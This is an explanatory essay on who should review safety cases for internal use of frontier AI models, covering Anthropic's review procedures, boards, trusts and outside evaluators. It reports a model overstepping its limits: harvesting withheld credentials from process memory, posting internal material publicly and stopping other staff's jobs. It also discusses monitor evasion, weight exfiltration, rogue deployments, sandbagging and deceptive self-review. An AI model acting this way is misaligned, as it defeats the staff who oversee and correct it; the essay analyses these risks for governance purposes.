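# Who should review safety cases for internal use of high-capability AI models

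## What is reviewed and what a reviewer can decide

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, use new models themselves before releasing them. Staff use a new model to write code, run experiments, generate training data and test other models. This internal use, also called internal deployment, can last for weeks or months before a release, and some models may never be released.

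A safety case is a document in which a company makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, in this case the internal use of a high-capability AI model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. In nuclear power and rail, a regulator must approve the case before it licenses an operator. AI has no such settled arrangement, and it is still an open question who should judge the argument, with what powers and on what evidence.

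### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The claim, which they call the objective, describes an outcome, with a number if possible. In their example, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million. The argument breaks the claim into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence, such as test results or expert reports, supports the smaller claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, including the model version, its safeguards, who can use it and for how long. The developer bears the burden of proof, and a reader should assume the system is unsafe until convinced by the argument.

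A safety case makes a claim about an outcome, so a company must show that it followed its own safety policy and explain why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable. A reviewer who only checks whether the company followed its policy is doing a procedural compliance review, and can pass a company whose policy is inadequate.

Suppose a company wants its research staff to use a new model, M, as a coding agent that writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests building the argument from three factors: means (whether the model could do serious harm, and do it covertly), motive (whether it is inclined to) and opportunity (whether access limits and monitoring would let it). A sketch of that argument might look like this.

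| Part | Sketch for coding agent M |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next three months, M's work as a coding agent adds no meaningful catastrophic risk beyond that of AI models already on public sale. |
| Argument | M is unlikely to attempt sabotage. If it did, monitoring would probably expose the attempt, and staff could reverse the damage. |
| Evidence | Tests that offer M an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave; records of M cheating on its training tasks; the share of planted attacks that the monitor flags; a report from a red team, people whose job is to break the safeguards. |
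| Scope | This version of M only, with monitoring on for every session, no power to change access controls, and human sign-off on any change to the training of later models. |

A reviewer can dispute something in each row, starting with the claim. The claim is about extra risk over public systems, the measure Delaney and colleagues recommend, but if public models grow more dangerous, the same wording permits more danger inside the company. Of the three factors, Delaney and colleagues expect missing means to be the first to fail as an argument, as models improve. They expect arguments about motive to matter most in the end, although motive is hard to measure in a model that may behave well only when tested.

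A real document of this kind exists for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic used heavily in-house for coding and data generation. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rests on two pillars, the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Anthropic then applied both to six routes to disaster:

- broad, low-level underperformance on safety research
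- targeted undermining of particular safety research
- hidden weaknesses in code that a later model could exploit
- poisoned training data for future models
- escape of the model's own weights, the files that constitute it
- a lasting unauthorised copy running inside the company

Anthropic's conclusion was that the risk was very low, but higher than for earlier models.

The evidence on monitoring shows that a reviewer's conclusion can depend heavily on a single step in the argument. The later version of Anthropic's main monitor flagged all five attacks from an internal exercise. It flagged almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy found by a red-teamer from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit such gaps competently unless somebody described them to it. This judgement about the model may well be right,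 but a reviewer who rejected it would have to interpret the monitoring figures quite differently.

### Why internal use escapes the ordinary checks

Definitions of internal use vary. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) limits it to systems available only within the organisation that developed them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the model's work, counting any model that does privileged tasks such as AI research, training-data generation or the upkeep of core infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can buy it too. The wider definition fits the problem better because a company can run a publicly available model in-house with fewer safeguards and more permissions than any customer gets.

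The difference in permissions can be large. A customer uses a model trained to refuse harmful requests, through a metered, logged interface. Employees sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal agent may read the company's private code, write to parts of it and start training runs, which lets it affect its successors. Delaney and colleagues describe how a misbehaving model could corrupt the data, code or tests that shape the next generation, with compounding effects that staff may struggle to detect.

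Outsiders see very little of this. When a company sells a model, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. As Kwon and Casper point out, internal use produces no such signals, and outsiders get information only when the company releases it. Even where the law now requires reports on internal use, the regulator depends largely on what the company tells it. Staff can also retrain internal systems, connect them to new tools or combine them with other models at any time, without the pause that a product launch imposes.

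Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. The company opened an early version to them on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. A few outsiders, all chosen by Anthropic, also had access in that period. *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) mentions a small early group, and Anthropic also gave the model to external testers, including government organisations. The company's most recent Risk Report, its periodic public account of catastrophic risks from its models, had covered no model more capable than the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not publish its risk assessment for Mythos Preview until the day it announced the model.

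Internal use can last longer than six weeks. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, according to Delaney and colleagues. The concern has also persisted since the spring. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported warnings from more than two dozen sources that AI's power was growing dangerously faster than humans' ability to control it.

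### Before, during and after use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the announcement of Mythos Preview, describes how the company reviewed the model before staff could use it widely. Staff could start using earlier models as soon as tests during training looked satisfactory. This time Anthropic kept the model out of its agentic tools for 24 hours and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions), interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests, looked for deliberate underperformance on dangerous-capability tests, and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leadership reviewed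 the recommendation and lifted the block.

A few dozen significant incidents followed, nearly all with early versions of the model. In several cases, the model searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that staff had chosen not to give it. It posted internal material on a public web page. When asked to stop one evaluation job, it stopped every similar job on the server, including other people's. Anthropic interprets these episodes as reckless shortcuts towards assigned tasks, with no hidden goal, and thinks the risk was manageable. It concedes that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them, and that the 24-hour window caught none of the most concerning behaviour.

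The reasons would apply to most reviews of this kind. Automated tests cannot easily reproduce very long working sessions. Rare behaviour appears only across many sessions, and a small test group cannot reproduce the variety of a whole company's work. A one-day limit also encourages reviewers to focus on blatant failures.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, conclude that control can no longer centre on testing before deployment. They want companies to widen use in stages, monitor the model during use, handle incidents as they arise and renew permission repeatedly. The Mythos episode supports them on detection, because monitored use revealed problems that the review window had missed. It supports them less on prevention. Anthropic got through these incidents and changed the model's training in response, but nobody can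 recall stolen model weights. A review has to come before use to prevent harm of that kind, even if its evidence is thin. Anthropic intends to repeat the review for future models.

Once internal use has begun, somebody must decide what triggers another review. Delaney and colleagues propose requiring a new or revised safety case within 14 days whenever the risk from means, motive or opportunity has risen since the last report, or after a serious and unforeseen incident. A bug fix or a single new tool would not count, but many small changes together might, so they also propose a quarterly report as a backstop. The 14-day deadline may suit a regulator but be slow for a model already in use, since it is a third of the time between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement.

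A review held after a model has been used cannot stop that use, but it can establish what happened and change the terms for the next model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that developers have tended to produce alignment safety cases after building a model, at the point of deployment, whereas in some other industries work on the case starts before the system exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology at all.

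### Four jobs that go by the name of review

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which a developer writes the safety case, somebody reviews it, and a decision-maker receives the result. They add that the reviewer and decision-maker can be the same, as when a regulator does both. People also use the word "review" for at least four different jobs.

One way to review a safety case is to criticise its argument by looking for a missing route to harm or a step that does not follow. For coding agent M, a critic might ask why good behaviour in short tests should carry over to sessions lasting a day. This takes knowledge and time, but may not require access to anything beyond the document.

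To check the evidence, a reviewer has to go beyond reading the document and rerun tests, read logs or attack the safeguards directly. For example, METR's red-teamer spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

Whoever approves the internal use of a model has to answer for that decision. At Anthropic in February, the testing team made a recommendation, and research leadership lifted the block. A critic can be right about every flaw in a safety case without having any part in the decision to approve the use.

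The last job is to tell the public, or at least people outside the company, what the reviewer found. A reviewer can do the other three jobs well without doing this.

Confusion between these jobs causes practical problems. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models were incapable of scheming, meaning covertly working against their developers. Outside reviewers then compared it with the company's safety framework and the published documentation for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was a piece of research. They could still criticise the argument, but a reviewer cannot know what should follow if a case fails unless the company names the decision that depends on it.

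### Five properties of a reviewer

How much a review is worth depends on five properties of the reviewer.

- **Decision rights** are what the verdict can do. A reviewer may only advise, or may be able to demand an answer, approve the use or block it.
- **Independence** depends on who chooses, pays and can dismiss the reviewer, and on what the reviewer stands to lose by an unwelcome verdict.
- **Expertise** is the ability to follow the argument and notice what it leaves out.
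- **Access to evidence** runs from a redacted summary (one with the confidential passages removed) to the model itself, the monitoring logs and the staff who wrote the case.
- **Freedom to publish** is the reviewer's power to report findings without the company's permission.

A reviewer can have good access without having strong publication or decision rights. In a pilot that began in February 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make one highly robust against countermeasures. METR had good access. Each company provided its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March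 2026)* (2026) describes mixed terms for publication. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own confidential facts, and any of them could have left the pilot silently before approving disclosures. METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected which redactions it resisted. Its findings were advisory and did not bind the companies.

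Reviewers with more access are often less free to publish, because the details most useful to them may also help a competitor, an attacker or a misaligned model. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public general summaries and giving regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive detail. This protects the secrets, but people who read only the summary must trust someone else's account of the rest.

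### The candidates

Four kinds of reviewer could do some or all of this work. The first is the company's own safety staff and executives, who at Anthropic include a responsible scaling officer in charge of carrying out the safety policy. The second is the board of directors, or a separate body with similar oversight powers such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The third is independent experts, who may read the written case from outside or work inside the company as embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's. Anthropic has begun to use embedded evaluators, according to its chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The fourth is government, which includes regulators with legal powers over companies and technical bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and researches how to write safety cases for them.

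## Review by the company's own safety staff and executives

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer (RSO) decide whether the company's safety argument is good enough. They follow a procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework that the company rewrote in February and has amended four times since. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, as current when it updated the policy's web page on December 2.

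### From first draft to approval

The procedure applies to the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

1. Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.
3. The chief executive and RSO receive the report together with the internal criticism and any outside comments that have arrived. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any plans to develop or deploy models that depend on it can go ahead.
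4. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The board and trust therefore normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

Because the criticism accompanies the report, the two approvers cannot easily claim that nobody warned them, and the board can see what they chose to accept. But they don't have to answer the criticism in writing. The procedure also has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO, so it is unclear whether the RSO could block a model that the chief executive wanted to use.

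The RSO's job is as old as the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, Anthropic committed itself to appointing one in the first version, which dates from 2023. The duties now include:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the risk assessments
- checking major contracts against the policy
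- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports of possible breaches
- making judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies

Anthropic's policy gives a lot of responsibility to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who helps to write the rules, interprets them, applies them to particular models and hears complaints that somebody has broken them. There are some checks on the RSO, since the board must approve changes to the policy and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the RSO. The policy also bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. It sets no such condition for the RSO, and a chief executive could not meet one.

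The power to interpret matters because a model that the company uses only internally does not automatically go into a Risk Report. Anthropic must first determine that the model could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this standard. Coding agent M, which works with little supervision on tasks that staff assign, may or may not meet it, and the people who decide work for the company that wants to use M.

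### What happens before use and what happens after

The only part of this procedure that comes before internal use is a 24-hour review of the kind Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview in February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on this "pre-internal-deployment review process" in its argument about misalignment, alongside claims about the models' behaviour and the monitoring of their use. The company therefore now presents the review as part of its safety case.

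In February, research leadership decided to open the model to the rest of the staff. The RSO must approve "relevant" deployment decisions, which might include this kind, but the policy does not define which internal uses are relevant. The person accountable for the Risk Report may therefore be different from the people who allow staff to start using a model.

| Step | When it happens | Who acts | What it can change |
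|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of a new model | Before wide internal use | Testers recommend, research leadership decides | Can keep the model from most staff |
| 14-day wait, new in November 2026 | Before the model works on research to improve future models | Applies to every model that advances the frontier | Delays one kind of use |
| Monitoring and staff reports of breaches | During use | Safety staff, the RSO and other executives | Can lead to corrections |
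| Risk analysis of a single internal model | Within 30 days of a finding that its risks significantly exceed those already analysed in public | Anthropic's experts | Tells the public about the risk |
| Risk Report | Every three to six months, often after use has begun | Chief executive and RSO | Can change or stop further plans |
| Notice to the board and trust | After approval of the Risk Report | Chief executive and RSO | Informs both bodies |

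The 30-day deadline runs from the date Anthropic makes its finding about the risk, so staff may use the model for much longer than 30 days before the public analysis is due. If staff start using M on March 1 and the company concludes on April 15 that M's risks significantly exceed those of earlier models, the analysis is due on May 15, almost eleven weeks after first use. If the company never reaches that conclusion, no analysis is due.

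Anthropic has also committed to reviewing its decisions to put sufficiently risky models into internal use between Risk Reports. The next report must explain how the company made each decision and whether it still looks reasonable given what staff have learned since. This is useful, and few organisations promise to revisit their own decisions on a schedule. However, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, so they may be judging their own earlier decision.

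### Colleagues as critics

Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which acts as an internal critic of its safety arguments. The clearest account of the team's work concerns a 2025 pilot risk report. The drafters finished their main draft on August 20 and sent it to the team and METR for review. Anthropic describes several rounds of revision with both. Each reviewer saw evidence that was not in the report and wrote a review explaining how confident it was in the conclusions. Both agreed with the company about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic reports that the drafting and reviews led it to substantially revise its threat models, which describe how a model could cause harm.

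Anthropic also gave the team all the text redacted from its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In February 2026, it shared with the team the redacted passages of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Technical employees more broadly could also read the redacted text of both reports.

The pilot is encouraging evidence in favor of internal critics. If the Stress-Testing team had gone easy on its employer, METR would probably have reached a noticeably harsher view, which it did not. But both reviewers had worked with the drafters on the text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two teams working separately. They also reviewed the risk as it stood in early summer, when the models were already in use. And since both thought the risk assessment was right, the pilot did not show how the Stress-Testing team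 would behave if it believed a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

Internal criticism can also help outside reviewers. When METR assessed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about automated research, it read a draft of the internal review, five passages that the public version left out, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The sample was small and everyone in it worked for the company whose conclusion they were supporting, though people who work with a model may well understand its limits better than any benchmark can show.

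### What employees can see and report

Anthropic shares each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. All staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. One purpose is to let employees compare what they know with what the public is told. If they think the public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need, they can object.

Staff can report possible breaches of the policy under their own names or anonymously, and can choose who receives the report, including the RSO or an executive outside the RSO's line of management. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct confirmed breaches, protect staff who report from retaliation and update the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. In March,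 Anthropic (2026) published a revision of these rules that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

These channels work best for reporting broken rules. If an engineer finds that M's monitor was switched off for a week, although the safety case requires monitoring in every session, that is easy to report. But if the monitor was always on and the engineer thinks a clever model could evade it, nobody has broken a rule, and the complaint is about whether the safety case's argument is right. The engineer can raise it when colleagues criticise the next draft, but it may never lead to a formal investigation or notice to the board.

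Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. A dissenter who loses an argument inside the company can therefore take the concern outside it. But employees must still keep technical secrets, and many of the best objections to a safety case will depend on those secrets.

### A model reviews its own safety case

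Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models assessed in its August Risk Report, to review the report's assessment of misalignment risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave the model access to Anthropic's Slack messages, internal documents and codebase. Anthropic asked whether the report misrepresented anything, omitted anything important or redacted too much. The review took 24 minutes and included a warning about the model's conflict of interest.

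There is a good case for having an AI model help staff check a risk report. A report of well over a hundred pages contains many claims about what the company does, and the evidence for or against them is scattered through more messages and code than a human reviewer has time to read. A model can search a lot of that material quickly. It might find, for instance, an engineer's message describing an exception to a safeguard that, according to the report, runs everywhere. Staff could then check the message themselves.

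The central question is whether this model can be trusted. A model that is hiding harmful goals has a strong reason to approve a report that calls it safe, so approval is evidence of safety only to the extent that an honest model is more likely to give it than a deceptive one.

Some invented numbers show how little this may be worth. Say that staff start with a 2% suspicion that the model is deceptive. An honest model would endorse the report 90% of the time, because honest reviewers sometimes find real faults. A deceptive model would endorse it 99% of the time. After an endorsement, the probability that the model is deceptive is

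0.02 × 0.99 / (0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 0.022.

The suspicion has risen slightly, from 2% to 2.2%. With other numbers it could fall, but it will not change much unless there is reason to think a deceptive model would struggle to fake a favourable review.

If a model reviewing the report points to a false statement on a particular page and gives the file that contradicts it, a human can check the claim, so the model's motives matter much less. A deceptive model could still hide a serious problem among trivial ones, so a short list of faults would not prove that the report is sound. It makes sense to use such a review for leads and give its overall verdict almost no weight.

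Anthropic warns in its own policy that AI systems might come to do much of the research behind risk assessments at a point when they may also be good at manipulating evidence. It recommends very high standards of proof then, including careful analysis of whether a model has tampered with the evidence. A model from another company would have less of a stake in the assessment's outcome, but Anthropic would have to let it read the same private messages and code.

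### The 14-day wait

In November 2026, Amodei also announced that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable successors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. A few weeks before the announcement, the company had concluded that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

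The wait is meant to stop a misaligned model from corrupting the training of its successors, which is one of the hardest kinds of harm to reverse. The restriction covers only capabilities research, so staff could presumably use a new model for other work in the meantime. That might help, because the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only once many people were using it for real tasks. Two weeks of monitored work on less sensitive projects would give reviewers far more evidence than 24 hours of tests.

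However, a delay is only as useful as the work people do during it. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the delay and risk assessments for internal training as two measures against AI systems that build their own successors without human involvement. Together, they could amount to a proper review, with time set aside and a document to examine at the end. Without an assessment that somebody has to approve, the 14 days could pass with no review.

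Amodei wants the law to go further, and one of the five principles in the November essay is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under the proposal, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, with an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days. This would be a considerable change from a Risk Report every three to six months, because the decision to train or use a model would trigger the assessment.

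Lifland, who works on AI forecasting at the AI Futures Project, thinks the 14-day wait is worth having, partly as practice. The group's model predicts that keeping to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they do not measure how many more problems a reviewer would find in the extra time.

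### Who signs off at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply than Anthropic does. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company insiders reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, and so formally has more power than OpenAI's advisory group.

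Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, an internal governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate. The revision extended these reviews beyond public launches to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. So at all three companies, employees make the decision below board level.

Formal sign-off is of little use if internal use does not trigger it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, asked companies about this for the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, released in early December 2025. OpenAI replied that any model that had reached its framework's "Critical" capability level, or was expected to, would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not the company released it. OpenAI had no such models at the time. Another company had no formal risk management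 requirements for internal use, while a third required the same effort for internal use as for release.

The answers on outside testing were just as varied. One company had finished its external safety tests before broad internal use, one had finished only those on certain risks, and one finished them afterwards. Two companies restricted access to helpful-only models as a safeguard, and one of those also kept logs of all internal use for at least 30 days. No company chose the options of analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity or monitoring suspicious outputs live, though one wrote that its safeguards depended on the product and use. The companies gave these descriptions of themselves a year ago, and practice has probably changed since, as it has at Anthropic.

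### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a good test of insiders' judgement because it is hard to measure and a lot depends on it. Under the current policy, the company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if AI progress is running, or can be expected to run, at double its previous rate and automated research is a plausible cause. If Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold and heavily redacts the Risk Report, it must get an outside review.

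Anthropic was already finding this kind of judgement hard in February. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

METR's outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In METR's view, Anthropic's insiders had got the more important answer right, but they may have been too slow to recognise the warning sign.

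Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold for AI research. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, stated that this model had not met the threshold, although Anthropic was uncertain about that.

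As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. The difference may still matter, because the requirement for outside review depends on whether a *model* crosses the threshold. On a narrow reading, Mythos 5.2 would not trigger the requirement, even though the company has met the threshold. Anthropic may well choose the broader reading, and it has already voluntarily invited METR to review its work. But the RSO's job includes judgement calls like this, and this one would help determine whether the RSO's own approval gets an outside check.

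### What insiders know and what they want

The best argument for review by insiders is that they can act immediately on what they know. In February, Anthropic's testers reached a recommendation on Mythos Preview within a day. When Anthropic commissions a full external review of a Risk Report, it gives the reviewer 30 days to comment. If every internal model had to wait for such a review, companies would either delay each model by a month or find ways to avoid calling a model new.

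Insiders can also fix problems. Constantin reports that Anthropic recently found and repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company is moving more than 100 people into alignment, security and safeguards work, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. People who have built these models should be good at spotting what a safety case leaves out, although they may find it harder to believe that their former team's work is dangerous.

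Full access does not guarantee that anybody notices a problem. Anthropic runs filters that are meant to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web, citing the company's August Risk Report, reports that these filters did not run on 133 million chats by contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic published its February Risk Report during this eleven-month gap. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, lists other failures that the company disclosed in August, including AI agents with unmonitored access to sensitive systems.

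The same disclosures count in the insiders' favour, because Anthropic chose to publish them and outsiders would not otherwise have known about most of them. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from very low to low. Thezvi had been sceptical of Risk Reports but was moderately reassured by this one, assuming that the company was not leaving out the worst, which an outsider cannot test from the published report alone.

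The case against letting insiders make the final decision rests on their incentives. A chief executive is responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position, and a model that speeds up the company's own research is valuable from the first day of internal use. Amodei argues that a safety-minded company has more influence over its rivals when it leads the field, while conceding that being ahead also speeds the field up. Someone who holds that view has a safety reason as well as a commercial one to keep a powerful model in use, and the safety reason is harder to correct for because it may be sincere.

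Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks shows that its leaders will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage. No incident forced the delay, and Amodei described it as very substantial in such a close race. Lifland estimates that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. The executives also chose the length of the delay and can end it when they are satisfied. They would face a harder test if their own safety staff advised against using a model that a competitor was about to match.

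Lifland would rather let the government block internal use, despite "many huge problems" with the idea, than trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities. In its policy's recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic similarly says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is adequate.

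## Review by the board, a trust or an internal auditor

A board of directors can overrule or dismiss a chief executive, so it has more formal power over an unsafe model than anyone on the safety staff. How useful that power is for judging a safety case depends on what the directors learn about the model and how soon they learn it.

### What reaches Anthropic's board, and when

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see a Risk Report only after executives have approved it, and before any full outside review is finished. The outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board and then have 30 days to review it, so directors may have the report for about five weeks before they see the findings. Anthropic hopes to have outside reviewers finish before the board and trust consider a report, and may later require this.

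The board and trust must approve a report only when it relies heavily on marginal risk analysis, Anthropic's term for the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. If Anthropic also believes industry-wide risk is high, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors'. It must also describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

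A second opinion on this argument makes sense, because "others would do it anyway" can excuse almost anything. But the rule can, oddly, require fewer people to approve a claim that is bolder and harder to support. The safety case for coding agent M claims that M adds no meaningful risk beyond that of models already on public sale, which might well count as marginal risk analysis and need the approval of both bodies. If the drafters claimed instead that M's risk was very low in absolute terms, the chief executive and RSO could approve the report themselves. The directors could still object when they received the report, but staff would already be acting on the decision.

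GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require board sign-off before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. The company could not avoid the vote by writing an optimistic report, because the model's capabilities would trigger it. To cover a safety case like M's, the rule would have to count internal use as deployment. Someone would also have to decide whether a model had reached the capability level, and at present company employees make that decision.

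### The trust's powers

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. On April 29, 2026, Anthropic amended its policy so that the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic also promised the trustees regular briefings on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

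The trust's power to request a review fills a gap, because it applies even when a report is not heavily redacted and no model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The trust, the board, the chief executive and the RSO can each decide that a report is heavily redacted. The trust has less power over the choice of reviewers, because Anthropic selects them and the trust can only accept or refuse.

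However, a request for a review does not stop anyone from using the model. Suppose staff start using M on March 1 and the trust receives the Risk Report on June 1. If the trustees request a review that day, the comments will arrive in early July, four months after first use. The review may be private, and its conclusions do not bind the company. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, even without its consent, so it could take away the trust's new powers.

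The trust's power to choose directors is harder to take away, but it also has limits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed to sell shares to the public, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. If the committee refuses, the matter can go to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the listing.

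The trust can therefore count on three seats out of seven, one short of a majority. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees cannot control management's everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of directors they disagree with.

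Replacing directors is a slow and drastic way to deal with one doubtful safety case, and giving the trust earlier notice might be more useful. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company's charter before the listing entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. If Anthropic also had to notify the trust before the first wide internal use of a new model, the trustees could ask for a review while Anthropic was still deciding.

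### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's equivalent, the Safety and Security Committee, has a clearer power of veto. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors, and it oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The committee can require safeguards and even halt a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring.

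The committee used to have less power and independence. Chief executive Sam Altman was a member until September 2024. When he left, Fortune (2024) reported, the committee gained the authority to delay launches, where previously it could only make recommendations. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Kolter has since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee has delayed releases, which is much better evidence of its power than formal authority alone.

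This evidence is about releases, but staff can keep using a model that the company has not released. The committee's general remit probably also allows it to require safeguards on internal use. But if its reviews follow the release schedule, they may come after months of internal use, when the company has already taken much of the risk.

The committee also depends on management for evidence. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in 2024, The Decoder reported that senior management would brief it on the evaluations of major models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, the committee relies on the work of people whom management employs and can reorganise.

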